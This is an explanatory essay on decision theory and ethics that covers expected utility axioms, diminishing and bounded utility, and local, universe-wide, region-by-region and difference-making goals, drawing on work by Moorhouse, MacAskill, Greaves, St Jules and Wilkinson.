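# Diminishing Returns and Bounded Utility for Goals About the Whole Universe

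## Utility functions, diminishing returns and the scope of a goal

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe what consumers and investors want, and moral philosophers use them to describe what makes one state of the world better than another. Usually the outcome is something small, such as a holiday or a sum of money. But some people care how lives go in every galaxy that has life, so for them the outcome is the whole universe. They have to decide how amounts of good in different places combine, including whether to value a thousand galaxies of good lives a thousand times as much as one, and so on without limit.

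Standard decision theory allows her to answer either way, at least for gambles with finitely many outcomes. The reason has to do with where utilities come from.

### Prospects and the four axioms

Decision theorists call a set of possible outcomes, with a probability for each, a prospect (or a gamble, or a lottery). A coin toss that brings about two galaxies of good lives on heads and none on tails is a prospect, and so is one galaxy for certain. The expected utility of a prospect is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

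EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Here each x is an outcome, u(x) is its utility and p is its probability. Expected utility theory is the view that a rational person prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave what became the best-known argument for ranking prospects by expected utility. They began with a person's preferences between prospects and assumed nothing about utilities. They proved that if those preferences satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks prospects exactly as the person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the axioms and the doubts about them.

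Completeness means that, given any two prospects, she prefers one of them or is indifferent. This is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it is not obvious that anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Transitivity means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. Someone who breaks this rule can lose money. She swaps A for B and B for C, then pays a small sum to get A back because she strictly prefers it to C, so she ends up with A again and less money.

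Continuity requires that, given a bad, a middling and a good prospect, there is some probability at which an agent finds a gamble between the bad and the good exactly as attractive as the middling one. Many people who object that they would never risk death for ten dollars at any odds will still take a small risk of death by crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

Independence means that if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does after someone mixes the same third prospect into both in the same proportion. The French economist Maurice Allais found the famous counterexample in the 1950s. In one version there are a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 on every ticket and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure $2,400. In the second choice those 66 tickets pay nothing under either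 option, so one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33. Here many people choose the $2,500. The two choices differ only in what the 66 tickets pay, and in each choice those tickets pay the same under both options. So independence rules out the switch, and no utility function can reproduce it. People still dispute whether the switch is irrational.

Anyone who sides with Allais will want a different theory. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay on how hard it would be to reach a near-best future, covers only moral views that satisfy all four axioms, which is a common starting point.

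Conversely, ranking prospects by the expected value of any utility function gives preferences that satisfy the four axioms. So the axioms by themselves don't restrict how fast utility grows with the number of good lives, or whether it ever stops growing. But the basic form of the theorem covers only finitely many outcomes. Unbounded utility causes problems when there are infinitely many, as in the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing game whose expected payoff is infinite.

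### What the numbers mean

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. That ranking alone does not show whether they find Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and raise the chance of Cardiff until they are indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

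The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying each utility by 4 and adding 1 puts Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5, and leaves every preference between lotteries unchanged. Temperature works the same way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) points out, since multiplying a Celsius reading by 9/5 and adding 32 converts it to Fahrenheit. The ratio between 20 °C and 10 °C does not mean that one is twice as hot as the other, because the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F.

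Every such change preserves the ratio of one utility difference to another. The difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff on both scales (0.75 against 0.25, and 3 against 1). A utility of 4 means nothing until someone has chosen a zero and a unit.

This matters for the opening question because "twice as much" only has a meaning relative to a zero point. Moorhouse and MacAskill set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of a best feasible future at 1. They define a near-best future as more than twice as good as some other future if and only if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other future. For the question about galaxies, let the zero be a universe with no good lives in it. She values two galaxies exactly twice as much as one if she is indifferent between one galaxy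 for certain and a fair coin toss between two galaxies and none. If she prefers the certain galaxy, she values two galaxies less than twice as much as one.

### The amount of good and its utility

Much confusion comes from using the same name for the amount of good and the utility that a person attaches to it. The amount of good may be a number of good lives or a total of wellbeing. Counting lives measures that amount but does not determine how much utility the person attaches to it.

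The word "utility" is easily misunderstood because its meaning has changed. Until the early twentieth century, most writers used it for a psychological quantity, often pleasure minus pain. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguish that older sense from the one in decision theory, where utility measures whatever the agent cares about, such as her own comfort, her children's prospects or life in another galaxy.

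Each extra pound adds less to a person's wellbeing than the one before, so a thousand pounds does more for a pauper than for a millionaire. In *Modern utilitarianism*, Broome compares two views on whether wellbeing itself has diminishing value. The traditional utilitarian adds up people's wellbeing, so the goodness of a state of affairs is g₁ + g₂ + g₃ and so on. The "priority view" first applies to each person's wellbeing a function f that flattens as it rises, and then adds the results to get f(g₁) + f(g₂) + f(g₃) and so on. If f is the square root, for example, two people at levels 9 and 1 contribute 3 + 1 = 4, while two people at level 5 contribute about 4.47, although the total wellbeing is 10 in both cases.

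The priority view applies diminishing returns to welfare within each life, but not to the number of lives. A hundred people at level 9 contribute 3 each, for a total of 300, and two hundred contribute 600. Someone who holds this view therefore still values two equally good galaxies twice as much as one. To avoid this, she has to apply the flattening function to the total across all lives.

One school of thought denies that utility can have diminishing returns in the amount of good. It relies on Bernoulli's hypothesis, as Broome (1992) uses the term in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, which is the claim that the best prospect is the one with the greatest expected amount of good. If the hypothesis is true, utility is simply the amount of good on some scale, so it cannot level off as the amount of good grows. But the hypothesis is not part of expected utility theory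 and needs a separate argument.

Philosophers also disagree about what a utility function is. Some hold that it measures something real, such as strength of desire or perceived goodness, while others treat it as a convenient summary of preferences. The arithmetic is the same either way, but if the function measures something real, its flattening can mean that the second galaxy counts for less. If it summarizes preferences, the flattening shows only that she is cautious about gambles with good lives at stake.

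### Four functions

Below, x stands for the amount of good, assuming a single number can measure it. Utility is linear if each further unit of good adds the same utility. It has diminishing returns, or is concave in mathematical terms, if each further unit adds less than the one before. It is bounded if, however much good there is, it never rises above some fixed number, never falls below one, or both.

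Four functions serve as samples. The table sets the constants k and s to 100, purely for illustration, and uses natural logarithms.

| Amount of good x | x | log(1+x) | x/(x+k) | 1−exp(−x/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.0099 | 0.00995 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.40 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.62 | 0.500 | 0.632 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.909 | 0.99995 |

The first function is linear. The logarithm has diminishing returns but no bound. The last two have diminishing returns and never reach 1, though they approach it at very different speeds. To get 99% of the way, x/(x+k) needs x = 9,900, and 1−exp(−x/s) needs only about 461. (Its bound lies above only: if x goes negative because bad outweighs good, this function falls without limit.)

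Utility functions can be rescaled freely, so comparing 4.62 in one column with 0.500 in the next is meaningless, but comparing steps within a column is fine. The logarithm rises by 2.22 from x = 10 to x = 100 and by about the same amount, 2.29, from 100 to 1,000. For x/(x+k), the two steps are exactly equal. These steps don't show which function is bounded. The difference appears between 1,000 and 10,000, where the logarithm rises by another 2.30 but x/(x+k) rises by only 0.081, a fifth of its previous step.

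So diminishing returns do not imply a bound. With enough good, the logarithm exceeds any given number; it passes 100 when x reaches about 2.7 × 10⁴³. The claim that there is a limit to how good things can get is much stronger than the claim that each galaxy adds less than the last, though the two are easy to confuse.

The four functions also treat gambles differently. Let one galaxy of good lives be 100 units, and suppose that nothing else exists. For a gamble between two galaxies and nothing to match one galaxy for certain, the chance of two galaxies must be u(100) divided by u(200), because all four functions are zero at zero. That chance is 50% for the linear function, 87% for the logarithm, 75% for x/(x+k) and 73% for 1−exp(−x/s). The logarithm is the most cautious of the four at this scale, even though it is unbounded.

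With the linear function, a 10% chance of a larger prize matches the certain galaxy once the prize reaches ten galaxies. With the logarithm, the prize has to reach about 10¹⁸ galaxies, and an even larger one would justify a smaller chance. With x/(x+k), no prize is large enough. She always needs a chance above 50%, because a single galaxy already takes her halfway to the bound. With 1−exp(−x/s), she always needs a chance above about 63%.

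Philosophers disagree about whether utility has a bound. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents the case against a bound by asking whether there could be an endless series of states, each better than the last by the same amount of utility.

### Scope and shape

So far we have discussed the shape of a goal, meaning how utility grows with the amount of good. A goal also has a scope, meaning how much of the universe its utility depends on. The utility of a universe-wide goal depends on everything that exists, while the utility of a local goal depends only on what happens in one region.

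Someone can care about every place equally and still value two galaxies at less than twice the value of one. People often infer otherwise, reasoning that if she cares about the second galaxy as much as the first, the two together must be worth twice as much as one. Suppose the galaxies hold amounts x₁ and x₂, and her utility is log(1 + x₁ + x₂). Swapping the two amounts leaves her utility unchanged, so she favours neither place. With 100 units in each, either galaxy alone gives a utility of 4.62 and both together give 5.30. Whichever galaxy comes second adds only 0.69. To conclude that two galaxies are worth twice as much as one, she must also assume separability, which means that she may ignore whatever is the same under both options.

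Every combination of scope and shape is consistent. Suppose a home region holds 100 units of good and the rest of the universe holds 900. The amount elsewhere then doubles to 1,800, while the amount in the home region stays the same. The table gives the utility before and after this change.

| | Linear, x | Bounded, x/(x+100) |
|---|---|---|
| Universe-wide goal | 1,000, then 1,900 | 0.909, then 0.950 |
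| Local goal | 100, then 100 | 0.500, then 0.500 |

The top left cell contains classical total utilitarianism. The top right describes someone who values good lives anywhere, but for whom the universe can come close to being as good as it could ever get. The bottom left describes someone who wants as many good lives as possible in her own region, without limit, and is indifferent to the rest of the universe. The bottom right describes someone who wants her region to do well, but for whom further gains there count for less and less. Each of the four is a function from outcomes to numbers, so each satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for finite gambles. A person may find some of them unattractive, but she cannot dismiss any of them as incoherent for violating those axioms.

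The table leaves out at least one scope, that of a difference-making goal, which depends on the change an agent makes rather than on how much good exists in total. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat a bound on the value of the whole universe and a bound on the difference humanity makes to it as separate views. They compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On the second view, only what people do inside the bubble counts, however many other bubbles there are. If the bound is on the value of the whole universe, good lives on distant planets can bring utility close to the limit before humanity has done anything. A claim that value has an upper limit therefore needs to specify what the limit applies to.

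A person working out her own answer therefore does best to start by deciding which part of the universe her goal covers. Next she can ask whether a universe-wide goal has to be a sum over places. If she settles on diminishing returns, she needs to know how they affect ordinary choices, which touch only a tiny part of what exists. She then has to consider whether an unbounded function can handle gambles with infinitely many outcomes, and what drawbacks a bounded one has. An infinite universe raises a separate problem, because the total amount of good may no longer be a number. Finally, she has to choose while unsure which function is right and how large the universe is.

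## Deciding which part of the universe the goal covers

A goal about the universe has to turn amounts of good in many places into a single utility. Divide the universe into regions, and let x₁ be the amount of good in the first region, x₂ the amount in the second, and so on. Four formulas cover most of what people have in mind:

- A local goal: u(good in R), where R is the one region she cares about.
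- A universe-wide goal: u(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + …).
- A region-by-region goal: u(x₁) + u(x₂) + u(x₃) + …
- A difference-making goal: u(X − B), where X is the total amount of good everywhere and B is the total that would have existed if she had done nothing.

If u is linear, the last three formulas rank prospects identically. Adding up the regions before or after applying u makes no difference, and subtracting B lowers the expected utility of every option by the same amount. So a person who counts good lives linearly never has to decide which of the three formulas she holds, but a person with diminishing returns does.

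### Adding before or after applying the function

Let u(x) = x/(x+1), and compare two universes. One has 100 units of good in a single region and none elsewhere. The other has 1 unit in each of 100 regions.

A universe-wide goal applies u to the total across all regions. That total is 100 in both cases, so both universes get a utility of 100/101, or about 0.99. A region-by-region goal applies u to each region and then adds the results. The single full region still gets about 0.99, but the hundred regions in the other universe get 1/2 each, for a total of 50.

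Each further region with one unit in it adds another half, however many such regions already exist, so a million of them give half a million. The region-by-region goal therefore has steep diminishing returns within each region but is linear in the number of regions. The priority view has the same structure, but applies it to lives instead of regions. Someone can consistently think that extra good in one galaxy soon stops mattering much and that a second galaxy matters exactly as much as the first.

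Moorhouse and MacAskill's account of linear views fits her quite well. They argue that, on such views, each sufficiently large parcel of resources contributes to the value of the world independently of the rest. There is then a most efficient way to arrange resources, and the best outcome contains as many copies of that arrangement as possible. The arrangement might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. For the region-by-region goal, a parcel is large enough once it contains a whole region.

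This matters to anyone who adopts a bounded function because she distrusts long shots. Suppose she can have one unit of good in each of nine regions for certain, or a 1% chance of one unit in each of a thousand regions and otherwise nothing. Under the universe-wide goal, the sure option is worth 0.9 and the gamble about 0.01. Under the region-by-region goal, the sure option is worth 4.5 and the gamble 5, so she takes the gamble. Each region can contribute at most 1, but the total is unbounded if there is no limit on the number of regions.

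The region-by-region goal also puts a very high value on spreading good out. One unit in each of two regions gives a utility of 1, which no amount of good in a single region can reach. Two contented villages in different regions therefore outrank any number of contented villages in a single region. A function that levels off more slowly, such as x/(x+1,000), has the same problem at a larger scale, because two regions with 1,000 units each still outrank a single region with any amount.

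### Where one region ends and the next begins

A more basic difficulty with the region-by-region formula is that its result depends on how someone draws the regions. For example, suppose 100 units of good are spread evenly across a universe divided into equal regions, again with u = x/(x+1).

| Number of regions | Good in each | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 |
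| 50 | 2 | 33.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 66.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99.0 |

The same universe can score anywhere from 0.99 to almost 100, depending on how it is divided into regions. With one region, the formula is the same as the universe-wide goal. As the regions shrink, the score approaches the plain total, because x/(x+1) is nearly equal to x when x is very small.

The different scores matter because they can change the ranking of options. Suppose she can bring about 3 units of good in one valley or 1 unit in each of two neighbouring valleys. If each valley is a region, the first option scores 0.75 and the second scores 1, so she should spread the good out. If the two valleys form one region, the first option still scores 0.75, but the second scores only 0.67. She should now concentrate the good in one valley, although only the regional boundary has changed.

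Natural boundaries such as those between galaxies do not solve this, because galaxies merge. If two galaxies with one unit of good each merge without changing any of the lives in them, the sum falls from 1 to 0.67. Civilizations have the same problem, since two may become one through trade and migration. The boundary between one person's life and another's is probably the least arbitrary. But if she draws the regions there, she ends up with the priority view, and her diminishing returns no longer apply to places.

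She can still defend a larger unit if she can say why it matters. She might think a shared culture is a good of its own and that each further member adds less to it. Then her regions are cultures, and two cultures in the same valley count as two regions.

### Which preferences fit which formula

One way for her to find out which formula she holds is to imagine that astronomers discover a billion happy people in a distant galaxy, far out of reach. With a local goal, her utility doesn't change. With a universe-wide goal, it rises, and if u has diminishing returns, further good at home now adds a little less than she had thought. For choices that are small relative to the whole, though, u is close to linear. With a region-by-region goal, her utility rises by a fixed amount and the value of good at home stays the same. With a difference-making goal, nothing changes, because those people are in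 both X and B.

A concern for the number of happy people, wherever they live, is a universe-wide goal, whether u is linear or levels off.

A wish for a good life for one's own community is sometimes a local goal. But many people who work for their own town also think that every other town should do well, and that somebody there should see to it. Their goal is closer to the region-by-region formula. A person can tell which kind of goal she has by asking whether she would accept a small loss at home for a large gain in a community she will never meet. Intermediate goals are also possible, which give less weight to places farther away.

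None of the four formulas accounts for variety. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a possible future made up almost wholly of identical lives, each as good as a life can be. If diversity matters, such a future might miss out on almost all value. A goal that values variety applies diminishing returns to each kind of life, wherever it occurs, so its formula is u(good of kind 1) + u(good of kind 2) + ... If u(x) = x/(x+1) and each life counts as one unit, the region-by-region goal gives 50 to a hundred copies of the same life, one in each of a hundred galaxies, and 0.99 to a hundred different lives in one galaxy. The variety formula reverses these scores. It has its own boundary problem, since someone has to decide how different two lives must be to count as two kinds.

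### Wanting to make a difference

People who give to charity often say that they want to make a difference. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) ask whether this is the same as wanting the world to be better. In their terms, a purely benevolent person prefers A to B if and only if A is better than B. Someone with difference-making preferences prefers A to B because the difference she makes is better with A.

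In Greaves and colleagues' first case, Abdullah and Jacinta are both passing a pond where a child is drowning. There is room for only one rescuer, and Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who rescues the child. This does not raise u(X − B), which compares how the world goes with how it would have gone, because the child would have been better off with Abdullah. So Greaves and colleagues set aside direct causal impact and focus on comparing outcomes.

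Even that comparison can produce odd wishes. Jon hears of a landslide in the next town. If it is severe, he will save six people and fourteen will still die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Jon hopes it is severe, because he would then save more lives. Greaves and colleagues compare him to a patient who would rather have an illness that takes fourteen years off his life even with treatment than one that takes off a single year, because treatment recovers more years in the first case. They admit that Jon's wish does little harm, since he can't choose how severe the landslide is and will help either way.

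Uncertainty makes the problem more serious. Suppose that two states of the world are equally likely, and that she can act or do nothing.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total good if she does nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Total good if she acts | 11 | 1 |
| Difference she makes | +11 | −9 |

If she does nothing, the world is equally likely to end up with a total good of 0 or 10. If she acts, it is equally likely to end up with 1 or 11. Acting therefore gives at least as high a chance of reaching any level of good, and a higher chance of reaching some levels, such as 1 and 11. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance. Anyone who prefers more total good should act, however cautious they are. For example, if utility is u = x/(x+1), where x is the total good, acting has an expected utility of 0.71 and doing nothing has 0.45.

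Now suppose she has diminishing returns in the difference she makes and counts gains only up to 5. She values the outcome at +5 in one state and −9 in the other, for an average of −2, so she refuses to act.

She goes wrong by subtracting before she applies the function. She would act if she first applied an increasing function to the totals and then took the difference u(X) − u(B). Greaves and colleagues note in *On the desire to make a difference* that an agent avoids this trouble if she maximizes the expected difference she makes, either to goodness itself or to some strictly increasing function of it. In a talk of the same name, Greaves therefore advises people to be careful with the language of difference-making, but does not tell them to give it up.

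The agent can make the same refusal even when neither option risks doing harm. In a case that Greaves and colleagues call "Swap and sweeten", if the agent does nothing, a coin toss gives the world 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 either way, so the world gets 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and more than 20 on tails, say 30, so the world gets 10 or 30. B stochastically dominates A. But if her utility is the square root of the difference she makes, she chooses A, because its expected utility is √10, or 3.16, while B's is half of √30, or 2.74.

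Greaves and colleagues think many donors reason this way. Mustafa has $1,000 to give and is choosing between a charity that distributes bednets and one that treats children for worms. He thinks the bednets are slightly better in expectation, but he gives each charity a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Splitting the money might cut the chance that he achieves nothing to 25%, so he splits it. Evie is convinced that preventing human extinction has by far the highest expected value. But the chance that her $1,000 prevents extinction may be one in a trillion trillion, so she gives to a health charity.

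Both might call themselves risk-averse, but they are averse to risk in their own contribution. Caution about the total would not support their choices in the same way. Greaves and colleagues say that it can either strengthen or weaken Evie's reasons to work against extinction, though one might expect it to strengthen them, since she could help prevent that catastrophe.

### Two cautious donors

People with difference-making goals can also achieve less together than they could have. Suppose Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to a tenth of a life. The risky project has equal chances of saving four lives or none, and if both men choose it, exactly one of them will save four. Let each man's utility be the square root of the difference he makes. His expected utility is √1.9, or about 1.38, from the safe project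 and half of √4, or 1, from the risky one. Both therefore choose the safe project and together save a net 3.8 lives, although they would have been certain to save 4 if both had chosen the risky one.

Well-meaning people can also fail because they guess wrongly about each other, as when two friends who only want to have lunch together go to different restaurants. But Rio and Renzo have made no mistake about the facts or about each other. Greaves and colleagues prove that if agents have the same probabilities and the same utility function over outcomes, and all maximize expected utility, there is always some stable combination of choices that no other combination is sure to beat. Rio and Renzo have different utility functions, because each counts only his own contribution.

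A similar thing happens to people who dislike unknown probabilities. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Someone draws one ball from each. Bussaba wins if the ball from her chosen urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win saves ten lives with the first urn and slightly more with the second. If both bet on the second urn, exactly one of them wins, so together they are certain to save more than ten lives. But each prefers known odds for her own bet, so both choose the first urn and save exactly ten.

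Rio and Renzo could escape the problem by caring about the difference they make together. Greaves and colleagues reply that it is hard to see why the group should include only the two of them. If it includes everyone who acts, the goal starts to look like ordinary concern for how the world goes. If it includes only humanity, Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a bound on the difference made still violates stochastic dominance, no matter how the view treats goods and bads.

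### The case for caring about one's own contribution

Greaves and colleagues claim that the troublesome difference-making preferences cannot come from pure benevolence, not that difference-making preferences are always wrong. Benevolence gives everyone the same aim, while a difference-making goal is agent-relative, meaning that it gives each person a different aim. For example, Rio wants Rio to save lives, and Renzo wants Renzo to save them. Many respectable aims are agent-relative, such as a parent's aim that her own children do well. A moral view may have room for such aims alongside benevolence.

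The most natural motive is a desire for a meaningful life. If Evie's donation to a health charity saves children's lives, she has done something significant. A donation to extinction prevention will almost certainly change nothing, in which case her sacrifice was, in one sense, for nothing. It seems reasonable for her to want to avoid that.

Greaves and colleagues doubt that this motive is coherent. Donors like Evie usually want to find meaning through benevolence. Once she sees that her preferences conflict with benevolence, she can hardly think that acting on them makes her life more meaningful in that way. This is a good reply to Evie, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants to have accomplished something herself, as a climber wants to have reached the summit. Her goal is consistent, but she can't defend her choice in the 0-or-10 case as concern for the people affected, because their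 prospects are better if she acts.

### Better than what?

A difference-making goal also needs a baseline, because X − B can't be calculated until B is chosen. Greaves and colleagues accept "doing nothing" as a baseline for the sake of argument, and point out that if the notion is incoherent, these goals fail for that reason alone. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, is quite sympathetic to something like these goals but thinks the choice of baseline undermines the standard version. If only consequences matter, inaction is one more option, and it is unclear why the other options should be measured against it. A donor with a standing monthly payment does nothing by letting it continue, so switching charities counts as the risky act and her existing choice gets an unjustified advantage.

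In St Jules's simplest example, a tornado strikes in the first of two equally likely states if a person does nothing, and in the second if she acts. The chance of a tornado is 50% either way. But compared with doing nothing, acting is equally likely to prevent a tornado or cause one, so anyone averse to risk in the difference she makes will do nothing. Since almost any act may have distant side effects of this kind, he suspects that such people would generally favour inaction.

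One remedy is to treat gains and losses alike. If she caps both at 5 in the 0-or-10 case, she sees +5 and −5. This removes the bias towards inaction but leaves her indifferent between the two options, even though acting is stochastically dominant.

Another is to drop the fixed baseline and measure each option against its rival. Greaves and colleagues warn that, combined with aversion to risk in the difference made, this leads to preferences that go round in a circle. A similar circle appears with the double cap. Take three equally likely states and three options, each of which gives a total of 0, 10 or 20 depending on the state:

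| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Compared with A, option B gains 10 in two states and loses 20 in the third. With gains and losses capped at 5, these count as +5, +5 and −5, so she prefers B to A. For the same reason, she prefers C to B and A to C. Her preferences violate transitivity, even though all three options give the same probability of each outcome for the world.

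St Jules considers several other baselines, such as an option picked at random, the best option available, or every option in turn. With most of these, whether an agent prefers A to B can depend on whether C is also available. Some also undo the caution that made the goal attractive. For example, suppose an agent can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. If the long shot is the baseline, saving the one life has a one-in-a-million chance of turning out almost a million lives worse than the baseline. A sufficiently cautious function gives that loss so much weight that the agent takes the long shot.

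He also suggests sorting each option's states from worst outcome to best before comparing them, so that the worst outcome of one option is compared with the worst of the other, and so on up to the best. In the tornado case the differences then disappear, and she is rightly indifferent. In the 0-or-10 case she compares 1 with 0 and 11 with 10, sees a gain of 1 each time, and acts. Sorting removes the conflict with stochastic dominance, but it makes her choices depend on how much good exists among people she cannot affect.

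## Checking whether a universe-wide goal has to be a sum

A person can care about every place equally without valuing the universe as the sum of its parts, as with the earlier function log(1 + x₁ + x₂). Her goal has to be a sum only if she also accepts some principle about what she may ignore or whose preferences she must respect. Several such principles are attractive, but they don't all lead to the same kind of sum.

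### Choices without risk

Suppose first that she knows what each option will bring about. The relevant principle is then separability. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) define it for populations in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*: X together with a background Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y.

Separability can greatly reduce how many numbers an agent needs to specify her utilities. An exercise in *Separability*, a chapter of the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, concerns ten independent yes-or-no matters, such as whether each of ten galaxies contains life. Without any structure, she might need a separate number for each of the 1,024 combinations, but if her utility is a sum, she needs at most twenty, two for each matter.

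In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu proved that separability leads to a sum under fairly mild conditions. At least three regions must matter. Her ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, where continuous means that tiny changes in the amounts of good never cause a sudden jump in the ranking. She must also be able to compare what happens in any group of regions while ignoring the rest. Her ranking then has the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …, with one function for each region.

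With only two regions, a separable ranking doesn't have to be a sum. Suppose someone adds up the good in both regions and then adds the smaller amount again, because she wants neither region to fall behind. More good in either region always raises her score, and with two regions that is all separability requires. She is indifferent between (0, 3) and (1, 1), which both score 3, and between (1, 5) and (2, 3), which both score 7. If her ranking were a sum, each indifference would give an equation, and adding the two equations and cancelling the shared terms would make (0, 5) exactly as good as (2, 1). But she scores the first at 5 and the second at 4, so her ranking can't be a sum.

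Adding a third region shows that her ranking is not separable. Suppose her score is the total plus the smallest of the three amounts, and she must choose between (0, 5) and (2, 2) in the first two regions. If the third region is empty, the options score 5 and 4, so she prefers the first. If it holds 5 units, they score 10 and 11, so she prefers the second, even though neither option affects the third region. Someone with a separable ranking can find the gain in one region that exactly offsets a loss in another, and it will still do so whatever the third region holds. By repeating this, she can mark off steps of equal value in every region, and the value of a universe is the total number of steps in it.

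The theorem doesn't determine the shape of the functions. For example, the region-by-region goal, with u(x) = x/(x+1) in each region, is separable across regions. Getting from separability to the plain total requires the further assumption that boundaries don't matter. If two galaxies with amounts x and y can merge without any change in value, then f(x) + f(y) must equal f(x + y) + f(0) for all amounts, and the only continuous functions with this property are straight lines.

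In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson starts from people instead of regions. He assumes separability, that a world containing one person is better if that person is better off, and that it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare. If the range of possible outcomes is wide enough, these assumptions imply that the value of two populations together is the sum of their separate values. Total utilitarianism and the priority view both satisfy this.

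Her goal also doesn't have to be a sum if she gives up continuity. Suppose she always prefers the universe with less agony and considers happiness only to break ties. She can still ignore any background, but no sum of ordinary numbers reproduces her ranking, because no amount of happiness makes up for even the smallest amount of agony.

Even if she accepts all the assumptions, they settle only how she ranks outcomes that involve no risk. As *notes on separability* (2023) points out, any increasing function of the sum gives the same ranking, although that function need not be a sum itself. A universe with 300 units beats one with 200 whether her utility is x, log(1+x) or x/(x+100), where x is the total number of units. These three utility functions can lead to different choices only when she has to gamble.

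### Gambles against a known background

Suppose astronomers find b units of good in a galaxy that nobody can reach. Every outcome of every option now contains b more units than she thought. If she wants her choices between gambles to stay the same whatever b is, very few utility functions meet this condition.

This is because ratios of utility differences determine her choices between gambles. Suppose the first unit of good adds 1 to her utility and the second adds r. One unit of background good moves every outcome up a step, so choices that involved the first and second units now involve the second and third. For her choices to stay the same, the third unit must add r times as much as the second, or r². The fourth must add r³, and so on.

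If r is 1, her utility is linear. If r is below 1, each unit adds a fixed fraction of what the last one added, and the smooth version is −exp(−x/s). If r is above 1, each unit adds more than the last, and she seeks risk. Her utility must take one of these three forms. Johann Pfanzagl proved a result of this kind in 1959, and a 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made it familiar to decision analysts.

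The algebra for the exponential function is short:

−exp(−(x + b)/s) = exp(−b/s) × (−exp(−x/s))

The background multiplies the utility gain from every outcome by the same positive number, so it cannot change which option has the higher expected utility. Suppose s is 100 and she can choose between 100 units for certain and a 60% chance of 200. With no background, the sure option raises her utility by 0.632 and the gamble raises it by 0.519 on average. With a background of 10,000 units, both gains are multiplied by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the sure option is still better by the same proportion.

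So separability does not imply linearity, even for gambles, and it allows an upper limit on how good things can get. It does not allow a lower limit as well, because the exponential utility function has no lower bound. Starting from a total of zero, losing 100 units lowers utility by 1.72, and losing 1,000 lowers it by about 22,000. This may not trouble someone whose goal counts good lives and ignores bad ones, since her total never goes below zero. But if a goal also counts suffering, large enough amounts of it will outweigh everything else.

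With several regions, the exponential of the total is a product with one factor per region. Robert Pollak studied both additive and product forms in 1967. *Additive von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions* (2024), a short note on his paper, calls the product form "log-additive".

In practice she rarely knows the background. If it is uncertain but independent of everything her options depend on, the exponential still lets her ignore it in ordinary cases, because the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. This need not hold when the background is correlated with her options' outcomes. Wilkinson describes a coin toss in which one option gives 1 unit on heads and the other gives 1 unit on tails, so the two are equally good. Now add a background that contains 1 unit on heads and nothing on tails. The first option now gives a total of 2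 units or none, and the second gives a total of 1 unit for certain. If she must ignore this background too, she has to be indifferent between a fair gamble and its average. Among expected-utility maximizers, only those with linear utility are always indifferent between the two.

But few people would think this background irrelevant, since one option doubles a bet on heads and the other hedges it. Requiring her to be indifferent between them amounts to forbidding her to be cautious about the total. The unrestricted principle also conflicts with stochastic dominance once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes, as Wilkinson explains with an argument from Russell.

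Wilkinson therefore asks her to ignore only independent backgrounds. He argues that whatever such a background contains, she faces the same two options with every outcome shifted by the same amount. If she prefers one of them at every shift, she should prefer it overall. This requirement is enough to imply almost every verdict of linear utility. Some independent backgrounds are so widely spread, with such high chances of extreme values, that adding them to two options makes the one with the higher expected amount of good stochastically dominant. She must then prefer that option with the background included, and because she ignores the background, she must also prefer it without.

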